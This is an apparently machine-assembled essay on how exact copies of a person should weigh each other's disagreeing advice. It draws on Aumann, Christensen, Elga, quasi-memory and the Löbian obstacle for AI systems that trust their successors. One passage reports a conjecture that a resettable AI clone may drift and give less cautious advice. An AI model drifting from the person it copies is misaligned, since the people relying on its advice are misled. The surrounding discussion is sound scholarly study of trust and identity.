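A mathematical result supports Hanson's verdict. A person's prior is her degrees of belief before some evidence arrives, including how she would respond to anything she might learn. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their present opinions about an event are common knowledge, those opinions are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence and never show it to each other.

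In the earlier case, the archive left Lefty 90% sure of forgery, and an interview with the subject's daughter left Righty 25% sure. If they exchange only those two numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is, and both move to 75%.

Faithful copies have the same prior from the moment they wake up, but copying doesn't give them common knowledge of each other's later opinions. When Righty reads Lefty's letter, she knows what Lefty thinks, but Lefty doesn't know that the letter arrived. If Righty replies, she doesn't know whether her reply arrived, and the sender of each further letter has the same doubt. A conversation comes much closer to common knowledge. Until they talk, Lefty and Righty can disagree for months without either being irrational.

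Even a conversation may not be enough to end a disagreement. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. The two people must have common knowledge of which prior they share, that they both revise it by the rules of probability, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that neither of them updates on anything false. Lederman gives examples in which weakening any one of these assumptions lets people with the same prior disagree openly.

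The first two assumptions could easily fail for copies. If Righty suspects that the machine was faulty, she doesn't know that she and Lefty share a prior, even if the scan was perfect. And Pre sometimes reasoned badly, so neither duplicate can count on the other to revise her opinions correctly. Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that copies who talk will agree. But if they talk and still disagree, at least one of the assumptions is false, and they can try to find out which.

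### Could the copies have different priors?

Righty might say that she and Lefty have ended up with different starting assumptions after all, and that she is entitled to hers. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that she can say this only if she also believes something odd about where her assumptions came from.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who blame their different priors. He asks each of them to imagine a standpoint from which she doesn't yet know which priors nature will give them. Her actual prior should match what she would conclude from that standpoint on learning which priors they got:

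q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here E is any event, p₁ is her own prior, p₂ is the other astronomer's, and q represents her beliefs from the imagined standpoint. Because p₂ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, she must think that once she knows her own prior, she would learn nothing more about the universe from the other astronomer's. She must also think that she would have got a prior favouring a finite universe only in circumstances where a finite universe was more likely.

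According to Hanson, two people can keep different priors only if they disagree about how they came to have them. Suppose genes make one sister more optimistic than another. They do so by a random draw that has nothing to do with whether optimism is warranted, so a woman who accepts this should not be more optimistic than her sister just because of the draw.

Suppose the machine has a fault that makes one duplicate, chosen at random, quicker to suspect forgery, and that duplicate is Lefty. The fault was just as likely to affect Righty, whether or not anyone forged the letters. By Hanson's argument, neither duplicate can then treat her own level of suspicion as more reliable than the other's.

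People have no beliefs before their first ones, so one might object that nobody ever occupied the standpoint Hanson describes. This objection is much weaker for copies, because Pre could have considered the possibility of such a fault before she stepped into the machine and decided what she would conclude from it.

### Two copies split a bill

Christensen's best-known case is about a random slip. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets a share of $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely.

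Suppose the two are Lefty and Righty, that each gets 5% of such sums wrong, and that their errors are independent. The chance that Righty is right and Lefty is wrong is

0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

The chance that Lefty is right and Righty is wrong is the same. The chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. If two wrong answers always differ, the chance that they disagree is the sum of the three, 0.0975. Given that they disagree, the chance that Righty is right is therefore

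0.0475 / 0.0975 = 0.487

Righty was 95% sure of $43 before Lefty spoke, and she should now be about 49% sure. Lefty should also be about 49% sure of $45, and the chance that both are wrong is about 3%.

Copies' errors probably wouldn't be independent. Suppose instead that Pre's habits lead both duplicates to the same wrong answer on 4% of bills, and that each also makes a separate mistake on 1%. Each is still wrong about 5% of the time, but they now disagree on only 2% of bills instead of nearly 10%. When they do disagree, Righty should be about 48% sure of her own answer, so the disagreement is no easier to settle by asking who is more reliable.

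Christensen compares the friends to two watches of the same make and age, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. The owner of the first has new evidence that the second is fast, but also that her own is slow, and wearing the first is no reason to trust it more. He concludes that people should judge who is more likely to have made a mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute, so Righty can't argue that Lefty must be wrong because the answer is $43.

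Righty can sometimes dismiss Lefty's answer without breaking this rule. In another version of the bill-splitting case, the friend says each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks the first person can stay confident because she has checked her answer against the total and her friend evidently hasn't. If Pre always made that check, it would be very strange for Lefty to say $450, and Righty should wonder whether Lefty was joking or ill.

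### Equal weight and the replies to it

Elga (2006) defends a general version of Christensen's verdict, called the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Before working out the bill, Righty can estimate how likely she is to be right if she and Lefty disagree. On Elga's view, if they do disagree, she should be that confident in her answer, after allowing for anything she has learned about the circumstances. If she knew beforehand that Lefty would probably be the one in error when they disagreed in hot weather, she can favour her own answer on a hot evening.

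Elga's main argument is about two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever finding out who won. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect to have been right in about seventy of them and will conclude that she is the better judge. But she has only compared her friend's answers with her own. If Righty and Lefty reasoned like this, each could convince herself that she was the better judge, even though they have exactly the same abilities.

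A common complaint is that the equal weight view leaves people with too little trust in themselves. If 99 equally good judges have considered a question, one's own careful thinking seems to count for only a hundredth of the total. This is less troubling when the judges are copies. Suppose Righty gets $43 and the 99 other copies of Pre get $45. Under the earlier assumptions about shared habits, she should be almost certain that she slipped and about 96% sure that the answer is $45. Deferring to the other copies doesn't ignore her careful thinking, since they did the same thinking.

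Steadfast philosophers think people may often keep their opinions when others disagree. Some of them would let a person give her own judgement extra weight because it is hers. This reply fails when the disagreement is with a copy, because Righty has no more reason to favour the duplicate in San Francisco than Lefty has to favour the one in Los Angeles. Foley's version is more careful. He thinks a stranger's opinion loses its default authority when it conflicts with one's own, but that a person should suspend judgement if she has special reason to think the other is equally well placed. Righty has such a reason, so on Foley's view Righty should suspend judgement.

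Thomas Kelly's better reply is that it matters who judged the evidence correctly. He imagines two people, Right and Wrong, whose evidence supports a 20% degree of belief in some claim. Right arrives at 20% and Wrong at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, even though Right reasoned better. In a second case the evidence again supports 20%, but the two people start at 70% and 90% and settle on 80%. *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (Kelly 2010) argues that the rational response depends on all the evidence, not only on how opinion divides.

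In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen accepts that Wrong's final opinion is less rational than Right's. Wrong has responded properly to the disagreement but hasn't corrected his original mistake, while Right has responded properly to some misleading evidence. This seems the best way to reconcile the two views, but Righty can't tell from it which of the two she is. Kelly's second case is the more useful warning for copies, because if both have Pre's mistaken idea of the man's capitals, a compromise between their opinions can be as wrong as the opinions were.

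The steadfast reply that holds up best appeals to what people know about their own condition. Suppose Righty works out the bill on paper, checks it several times with a calculator, and gets $43 every time. Lefty appears to do the same but says the answer is $45. Two people who were both this careful would hardly ever disagree, so one of them is probably joking, lying, drunk or confused. Righty can rule out more of these possibilities for herself than for Lefty, so Christensen thinks she can stay fairly confident. She knows Pre's sense of humour very well, but she doesn't know whether Lefty has taken anything this evening. The reply helps much less if they did the sum quickly in their heads, because an ordinary slip is then by far the most likely explanation, and people don't notice their own slips.

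The equal weight view still has many critics. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that its believers seem to have to become less sure of it because not everyone believes it. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends the broader idea that equally good judges should move towards each other, while noting that someone has already declared it defeated. These disputes are mostly about people whose evidence and ability are hard to compare, so they give Righty little reason to prefer her own sum to Lefty's.

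### Whether both copies could be rational

Suppose two exact copies look at the same photograph of a letter, and chance events in their brains leave one 60% sure that the letter is a forgery and the other 40% sure. According to Uniqueness, the thesis Hedden relies on, at least one copy has misjudged the photograph. Permissivists, who reject Uniqueness, think the same evidence can sometimes support more than one opinion.

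Permissivism is attractive in cases like that of the two doctors, where people reasonably weigh simplicity and fit differently. But the copies weigh simplicity and fit the same way, so a permissivist who relies on such cases should agree with opponents of permissivism that at least one copy has misapplied the copies' shared standards.

A bolder permissivist could say that Pre's standards don't determine a single answer, so both 60% and 40% are acceptable. But then each copy knows that she could just as easily have reached the other's opinion, much as two instances of a language model can give different answers to the same question. Christensen's objection to permissivism is especially strong here. He imagines one of the doctors prescribing an excruciating treatment while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's diagnosis equally well. If the doctors were exact copies, the one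 who favoured the painful treatment would do so only by chance.

Christensen notes that, even if Uniqueness is true, the one rational response to thin evidence might be a range, such as 40% to 60%, rather than an exact figure. Both copies would then have made the same kind of mistake, by giving a more precise answer than the photograph supports.

Christensen once thought that Uniqueness was closely tied to whether people who disagree should move their opinions towards each other, but in an interview with 3:16 AM he said he now considers them largely separate issues. They might be separate because, even if evidence sometimes permits two opinions, Lefty's disagreement can still be a sign that Righty has made a mistake by her own standards.

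### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

When Lefty sends an argument that Righty disagrees with, Righty is reading something she might have written herself. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into a similar position. They asked 237 people in the United States to answer five short logic problems and explain each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had chosen an answer they hadn't, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

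When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than those for right ones (41%), so they were not just being contrary. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

A second experiment with 174 people tested whether seeing the problem again could explain the improvement. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Writing a justification hardly helped them find their mistakes. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Later, they saw their own argument presented as someone else's. Those who didn't notice it was theirs rejected it 58% of the time, with rejection rates of 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

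These figures leave out the roughly half of participants who noticed the trick, and those participants had answered correctly more often. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of those who remained may not have been paying much attention. The trick also changed two things at once, since participants believed that the argument was someone else's and that its conclusion differed from their own. Trouche and colleagues think people evaluate arguments more carefully when they disagree with the conclusion.

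If that is right, Righty may be a good critic of Lefty's arguments when the two disagree but a lax one when they agree. Sharing Pre's habits wouldn't prevent her from finding a flaw, since the participants found flaws in arguments they had written minutes earlier. But the participants also rejected more than 40% of their own good arguments, so Righty shouldn't assume an argument is bad because it fails to convince her.

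### How copies can settle a disagreement

Lefty and Righty should begin by comparing their evidence. Exchanging degrees of belief can be enough in simple cases, but exchanging the documents themselves is safer, because one duplicate may have misread something or both may have counted the same fact twice. If Lefty has seen a laboratory report that Righty hasn't, the disagreement may end once Lefty shares it, roughly as Hedden's rule about deferring to better-informed advisers would suggest.

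If they still disagree, each should recheck her work before seeing the other's reasoning. Language model instances that read each other's answers came to agree without becoming much more accurate, and copied people might do the same. Rechecking separately is very effective against slips. Suppose Righty adds up the bill again and gets $43, and Lefty, who had said $45, now also gets $43. If each new calculation has an independent 5% chance of error, both are at least 361 times as likely to get $43 if it is right as if it is wrong, so Righty should be more than 99% sure. She should be less sure if something on the bill, such as a smudged 7, could mislead them both again. If they still disagree after rechecking, they can exchange arguments and look for flaws.

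Only then should they suspect that one of them has changed. Hanson's *Agree With Young Duplicate*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a man who meets a copy made from a scan of him taken twenty years earlier. The older man thinks the younger is overconfident, and the younger thinks the older is making excuses for a disappointing career. Hanson expects the younger man to defer more often, because some of the older man's changes of mind come from information and thought. But neither should be able to predict the direction in which the other will still disagree with him. If the younger man can foresee that the older will still be more pessimistic after their next conversation, he should already be more pessimistic himself.

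Experience doesn't always make the older copy the better judge. A reader of Overcoming Bias replied that chess masters gain knowledge as they age but eventually get worse at the game, and may not notice until a younger player beats them. Lefty and Righty would do better to test themselves than to rely on how competent they feel. Each could judge twenty letters that neither has seen and whose authorship is certain. If Lefty does much worse, Righty has a reason, independent of the disputed letters, to discount her opinion. If they do equally well, Righty should give both opinions about equal weight and ask the rival biographer. If they agree about the letters but not about whether to drop the chapter, the cause may be a change in values, which this test can't detect.

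## Whether the receiver can tell that the adviser is a faithful copy

Righty could use a test with twenty letters to learn how well someone judges handwriting, but not whether that person is Lefty. A letter signed "Lefty" could come from an impostor, or from Lefty after the machine had copied Pre badly. Even if the machine copied Pre perfectly, someone could since have altered Lefty's memories or Righty's.

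### What a shared secret shows

Suppose Pre once hid a key under a loose brick and told nobody. Righty asks the adviser where the key is, and the adviser answers correctly. If an outsider had one chance in a thousand of guessing the place, and a real copy would almost certainly remember it, the correct answer multiplies the odds that the adviser has Pre's memories by nearly a thousand.

Knowing about the brick doesn't change the odds that the machine damaged Lefty's eye for handwriting, because a damaged Lefty would remember the brick just as well. So would a Lefty who had come to hate the biography and wanted to ruin it. Knowing a secret shows access to Pre's memories, but it doesn't show shared values or sound judgement. Even that access could be second-hand, since an impostor could have read Pre's diary or spent an evening with Lefty.

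A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge* (Harrelson, 2016) describes how people change a memory a little each time they tell it, until they can't tell which details they experienced and which they added. People also tend to recall the episodes that fit their picture of themselves. If Lefty has told the story of the key at three dinners this week, she may now sincerely but wrongly remember it being under a flowerpot. Righty would do better to ask about something dull that Pre never made into a story, and to check the answer against a document if she can, since her own memory may be the one that changed.

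Language models are easier to check in one respect, because a developer can compare two sets of parameters number by number to see whether they are identical. Someone who receives a reply over the internet usually can't make this comparison and has to trust the company about which model wrote it.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Righty may also have to ask whether she is the copy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain in an impregnable base on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. An organisation that never misleads anyone sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the organisation will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

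Elga thinks Dr. Evil and Dup should each be exactly 50% sure that he is Dr. Evil, and that Dr. Evil should therefore surrender. If Dr. Evil told himself that he is Dr. Evil and that Dup's troubles are not his, Dup would tell himself the same thing and be wrong.

This verdict rests on a principle that Elga calls Indifference. If two situations in the same possible world are indistinguishable from the inside, a person who could be in either should be equally confident of each. Without the restriction to one world, everyone would have to be as confident of being a deluded brain in a vat as of living an ordinary life. Indifference applies to Dr. Evil because he knows that the duplicate exists.

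Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil to tell that he is the original. He gives the example of O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking by the second. When O'Leary wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but this is no evidence that it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at two either.

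To show that the right figure is exactly 50%, Elga describes a sleeping man, Al. Researchers duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still be 10% confident of heads, because Al knew beforehand that someone would wake with exactly this experience. If waking with Al's memories were a reason to be more confident of heads, whoever woke would have that reason however the coin had landed.

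In another version, both men wake regardless of the coin. Let *a* be Al's confidence that he is Al and *d* his confidence that he is the duplicate. Suppose he then learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. He now knows what the man who woke alone knew, so he should also be 10% confident of heads:

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*d*) = 0.1

This is true only if *a* and *d* are equal.

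The result matters for advice when the original survives the copying. Suppose a machine leaves the original intact but damages the judgement of 5% of copies in a way they can't feel. A woman and her copy wake in identical rooms, and neither knows which she is. On Elga's view, each should think there is a 2.5% chance that her own judgement is damaged and a 2.5% chance that the other's is. The risk of faulty copying therefore gives neither a reason to trust the other's judgement less than her own. If a reliable label told one of them that she was the original, she could assign the full 5% chance of damage to her adviser.

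Elga is uneasy with the consequence that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all with experiences like his and all facing torture if they surrendered. He would then have to conclude that he was probably one of those brains and should not surrender. His enemies could respond with thousands of brains of their own. In the same way, someone could undermine a woman's trust in her own judgement by making 99 damaged copies who felt exactly as she did and telling her about them.

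### Weatherson's reply

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga derives a precise probability from mere ignorance. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has that kind of reason to assign a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks the question of who one is is like the question about the nuclear attack. Dr. Evil's confidence that he is Dr. Evil might be a range, such as 20% to 80%. Treating the two possibilities alike requires only that he give the same range to being Dup.

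Weatherson therefore rejects the claim that the man who wakes alone has learned nothing relevant to the coin. He compares the man to Jane, who knows nothing about horses and whose neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to choose which horse to bet on in a six-horse race. Before the race, Jane should think there is a one-in-six chance that the die landed on two. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, so she knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Her view about the die should now be as vague as her view about the horse. Similarly, the man who wakes alone knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no precise confidence that he is Al, he may no longer have a precise confidence that the coin landed heads.

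Weatherson also argues that Indifference gives strange results when there are infinitely many copies. Dr. Evil makes endless duplicates of a woman called Morgan and wipes each one's memory every fifty years forever. In invisible ink, he writes each duplicate's serial number on her left leg and the number of wipes so far on her right. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as big as her right. If the left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers are 57 or less, so by Indifference the probability is zero. If instead the right number is 68, only 68 of the infinitely many possible left numbers are less than 68, so the probability is one. The same happens with any other numbers, so Morgan would have to give up the plausible rule that if a claim has the same probability whichever of several possibilities is true, it has that probability now. Weatherson considers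 this good evidence against Indifference, but not a refutation.

The objection about ignorance is more relevant here because it applies even to a single duplicate. But it doesn't restore Dr. Evil's certainty, and it changes little for the two women in identical rooms. If each is between 20% and 80% confident that she is the original, the chance that her own judgement is damaged is between 1% and 4%. The chance that the other woman's judgement is damaged falls in the same range, so neither woman has a reason to favour her own.

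If evidence depends on what a person knows, as in theories such as Timothy Williamson's, the real Dr. Evil might have evidence that Dup lacks. But Dup would feel just as sure of having it, so neither could use it to find out who he is.

### Memories that someone might have replaced

Frank Arntzenius's story of the two roads to Shangri-La, from *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), involves no duplicate. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will get there. If it lands heads, he goes through the mountains. If tails, he goes by the sea, and when he arrives the guardians replace his memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. He knows about this arrangement in advance.

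A coin lands heads, so a traveller goes through the mountains instead of by sea. On the road he can see the mountains and is certain of his route. When he arrives, he remembers the mountains clearly, but he would have the same memories if he had come by sea. He should therefore be only 50% sure that he came through the mountains, even though nobody has touched his memory.

His loss of confidence appears to break the usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence, because he seems to have learned nothing new. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that such cases don't require breaking the rule. Either way, he can't tell from memory which road he took.

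The verdict is less drastic if the guardians are less thorough. Suppose they replace the memories of only 10% of those who come by the sea. The chance that a traveller who remembers mountains really saw them is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

If tamperers replace the memories of 1% of people, a given person's memory has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the possibility of tampering does not make memory worthless. How much support a memory still provides depends on how likely the person would be to have it if it were false.

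Righty could be in the traveller's position. Suppose she remembers a technician telling her just after she arrived that her scan had passed inspection. If the company gives that memory to every duplicate whose scan fails, her memory is no evidence that hers passed. Comparing memories with Lefty won't help, because the company could have given Lefty the same memory. She needs a record that the company would not have altered. Likewise, finding a mountain innkeeper's receipt in his pocket would help the traveller if the guardians alter only memories.

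### Remembering a life that may not be one's own

Lefty and Righty both seem to remember buying their subject's old desk at an auction ten years ago. If they are new people, neither of them was there, which raises the question of whether they know that the auction took place.

In ordinary usage, a person can remember an event only if she was aware of it at the time. Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970) introduced the term quasi-memory for a state that is otherwise like memory but requires only that someone, not necessarily the person remembering, was aware of the event. Ordinary memory is then one kind of quasi-memory. Roache's *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* gives Parfit's version of the definition, in which I quasi-remember an experience if I seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and my apparent memory depends on that experience in the right causal way.

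*A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006) explains that if I quasi-remember an action, I can infer that somebody did it, but not that I did. Dr. Evil should likewise trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's childhood, which may not be his own. Elga compares him to someone who knows that surgeons have given her another person's memory of a one-eyed teddy bear. She can be confident that somebody had such a bear.

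Suppose a woman learns that her apparent memory of being on a ship is not a memory of her own life. Gareth Evans thought she would only be guessing if she concluded that someone else was on a ship. Morgan defends Evans in *Memory without identity* by asking what supports that conclusion. If a trustworthy person tells her, "You are not the person from whose past your memory derives," she loses her reason to believe that she was on a ship. But the statement also implies that the memory comes from somebody's past. If she now believes that somebody was on a ship, she relies partly on what she was told, not on memory alone.

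Morgan uses this to argue that ordinary memories don't depend on first identifying oneself as the person they came from. Applied to copies, the argument implies that Righty can know that Pre bought the desk, but once she knows about the machine, her knowledge depends partly on evidence that it preserved Pre's memories. She can't prove that it did by citing how vivid the auction seems. But she can look up the sale in the auctioneer's records, and if many such memories check out, she has good evidence that the copying was accurate.

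Some philosophers doubt that a memory could survive a move into another mind. Marya Schechtman argues that what a memory is about depends partly on the rest of the person's psychology, so it would lose some of its content in a mind where it didn't fit. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that cases of fission suggest otherwise. Schechtman's worry is more serious for a single memory moved into a stranger than for Lefty, who has the rest of Pre's psychology too.

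A perfect duplicate would feel that the original's memories were her own. A person may also lack this feeling about memories that are his own. After a car hit him, a patient known as R.B. could recall scenes from his life but said he didn't feel he owned the memories. The researchers who described him concluded that the brain supplies the content of a memory and the sense of ownership separately. Roache finds it implausible that R.B.'s memories were normal in every other respect.

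### How much a copy may differ

Real copies might differ slightly from their originals, but some differences wouldn't matter to someone seeking advice. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, define four standards for whether a copy is close enough. They use "copy" loosely to mean a system that learns from the same data by a different method, or from different data by the same method. They assume that the user already trusts the original, and they compare the probabilities that the two systems give.

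One of their examples is software that estimates how severe a patient's hepatitis is. Suppose doctors care only about the moderate, major and extreme cases. The table gives invented percentages for one patient and, for each standard, a copy that meets it.

| System | Absent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Justifiably trustworthy copy | 60 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
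| Equally trustworthy copy | 50 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Weakly trustworthy copy | 55 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Almost trustworthy copy | 60 | 0 | 20 | 13 | 7 |

A justifiably trustworthy copy gives every result the same probability as the original does. An equally trustworthy copy has to match the original's probabilities only for the results that matter. A weakly trustworthy copy may give those results higher probabilities than the original does, but never lower ones, and it must agree with the original about which results are possible. An almost trustworthy copy doesn't have to agree about which results are possible, so it may rule out minor hepatitis altogether.

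The two looser standards suit a screening test, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed illness. They would suit Righty badly because, if forgery is the result that matters, an adviser who is 99% sure that every letter is forged counts as a weakly trustworthy copy of anyone less suspicious. All four standards also measure only whether the adviser agrees with the original, not whether their shared reasoning is sound.

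Copies of copies can drift apart even if each one passes a comparison with the copy before it. Suppose two identical systems give a 40% chance that a patient needs more tests, and each starts a chain in which every copy is made from the last. In one chain, each copy closes half of the remaining gap to 100%, so the chance rises to 70% and then 85%. In the other, each copy closes a third of the gap, so it rises to 60% and then about 73%. Every copy is weakly trustworthy relative to its predecessor, but Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two such chains need never agree again. Anyone who keeps making copies from copies should therefore compare the latest one with the first original as well as with its predecessor.

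Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counts two AI systems as the same if they do the same job and meet the same standards of trustworthiness to a compatible degree, even if they are physically different. This may be a sensible way to decide whether a hospital's software is still the same product after retraining, but it is less useful for choosing a second opinion, because two equally reliable systems could make quite different mistakes.

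### Models built to imitate particular people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could imitate particular people. They interviewed 1,052 people in the United States for about two hours each, then gave the model each transcript and had it answer a social survey as that person. The model gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the time.

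The participants took the survey again two weeks later and repeated their answers only about 81% of the time. The models were therefore about 85% as good at matching people as people were at matching themselves. A perfect copy of a participant would presumably also have given a different answer to about a fifth of the questions, so Righty shouldn't conclude that Lefty is a bad copy because they answer a few questions differently.

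Much of the 85% match came from knowing what sort of person was answering, since models that had only basic demographic details scored about 71% on the same scale. The score therefore does not mean that the models captured 85% of anyone's mind.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, later reported less favorable results. It tested models that had each been given one person's answers to a long set of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes from 19 new studies, the correlation between a person's answers and those of their "digital twin" averaged only about 0.2. This correlation shows how well the twins pick up differences between people. A twin that misses those differences can still often give the right answer when most people would give the same one. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

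Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes resembling a particular person from seeming human, since a chatbot with an invented personality can seem human without resembling anyone. Brunet concludes that partial clones are already plausible in a limited sense, because some systems pass short tests of human-likeness and some reproduce a good share of a person's survey answers. Those results are much weaker evidence about whether a clone could convince someone's spouse for years.

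Brunet proposes to score a clone by how well a judge can tell it from the original:

1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

If the judge picks out the original half the time, which is no better than chance, the score is 1. If she is right 75% of the time, it is 0.5. The score depends on the judge and the test, so a clone that fools a stranger for ten minutes may not fool a colleague for a month. Even a perfect score would reassure Righty only if the judge had tested the clone on the things Righty needs advice about.

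Brunet also conjectures that a clone that knows its operator can reset it may become less like the original over time, because its mistakes have no lasting consequences for it. If so, its advice could be less cautious than the original's, even if its memories were perfect.

Brunet thinks that over long periods a clone should have the same range of likely responses to each situation as the original, which Brunet calls climate fidelity. It doesn't have to do exactly what the original does, since the original could easily have acted differently too. One Lefty gives only one answer to each question, so Righty can't see that range. Someone with a hundred fresh copies could give them all the same decision and count their answers. If the copies were faithful, then across many decisions on which about seventy of them said yes, the original should have said yes about 70% of the time.

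## Whether a mind can prove that its copy reasons soundly

If Pre reasoned badly, even a perfect copy of her reasons badly. Righty might therefore want a proof that the way of reasoning she shares with Lefty never leads to a false conclusion. Logicians have shown that an idealised mind can't find such a proof unless its reasoning is inconsistent, in which case the proof is worthless.

### A theorem without its proof

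Suppose Lefty and Righty accept only what they can prove in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and sound if it proves only truths. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Logicians can code statements and proofs as numbers, so they can use Peano arithmetic, or any stronger system, to state and prove things about that system's own proofs.

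Lefty writes that she has proved a statement A, but she doesn't enclose the proof. Let □A stand for "T proves A". Righty has studied how Lefty works and can prove in T that Lefty reports only what she has proved in T, so she can prove □A. But to use A in her own work, she must prove A itself, and for that she needs

□A → A

or "if T proves A, then A is true". To accept Lefty's reports in general, she needs to prove this for every statement Lefty might report. That may look like a formality, since Righty already accepts each theorem of T once she has proved it.

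### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that T can prove □A → A only if T can prove A. If Righty ever found a proof of □A → A, she could turn it into a proof of A and would no longer need Lefty's report.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the conditions behind the theorem:

- There is a sentence S for which T proves that S is equivalent to □S → A. Informally, S is the sentence "If T proves this sentence, then A".
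- Whenever T proves a statement B, T also proves □B.
- T proves that if □(B → C) and □B, then □C.
- T proves □B → □□B.

Now suppose T proves □A → A. The argument then runs as follows:

1. S is equivalent to □S → A, so T proves □S → □(□S → A).
2. By the third condition, T proves □S → (□□S → □A).
3. By the fourth condition, T proves □S → □□S. Together with step 2, this gives □S → □A.
4. T proves □A → A by assumption, so T proves □S → A.
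5. S is equivalent to □S → A, so T proves S.
6. By the second condition, T proves □S.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves A.

If T could prove □A → A for every statement A, it could prove it when A is 0 = 1, and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T can't do that, so Righty can't prove in T that everything Lefty proves in T is true. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this special case is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

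Ahrenbach argues that the problem affects belief as well as proof. Logicians often model a rational person as someone who believes everything that follows from her beliefs, believes that she has the beliefs she has, and never believes a contradiction. If she can also consider sentences about her own beliefs, Löb's argument works with "she believes" in place of "T proves", and the model becomes inconsistent. Ahrenbach responds by weakening the model's assumptions. Real people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so it isn't clear how far the inconsistency result applies to a human Righty.

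### The Löbian obstacle and the thesis adviser

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for AI systems and called it the Löbian obstacle. Their program takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action will serve its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, and a successor whose every move it could predict would be of little use. Its trust therefore has to come from general reasoning about the successor, without predicting what the successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle.

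The program can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The successor will act only if T proves that the action serves the goal. To conclude that the action will in fact serve the goal, the program needs □A → A for every possible action, where A is the statement that the action serves the goal, and it can't prove that.

Benja Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) applies the problem to reports and explains why refusing them might be sensible. In the paper's example, a young mathematician believes a surprising theorem because her thesis adviser told her it was true. She has established that her adviser uses the same system of reasoning as she does and states only what the adviser has proved. The adviser learned the theorem from her own adviser after making the same check, and the chain continues back forever, in a world with no beginning. Everyone in the chain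 has a justification, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. Fallenstein concludes that something must decrease with each step back, so that the chain ends with a person who proved the theorem.

No real chain of advisers is endless, and Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to raise this objection. But mathematicians can describe endless chains in ordinary mathematics. If a system allowed this kind of trust, they could turn the story into a formal proof of a falsehood, whether or not the real world had a beginning.

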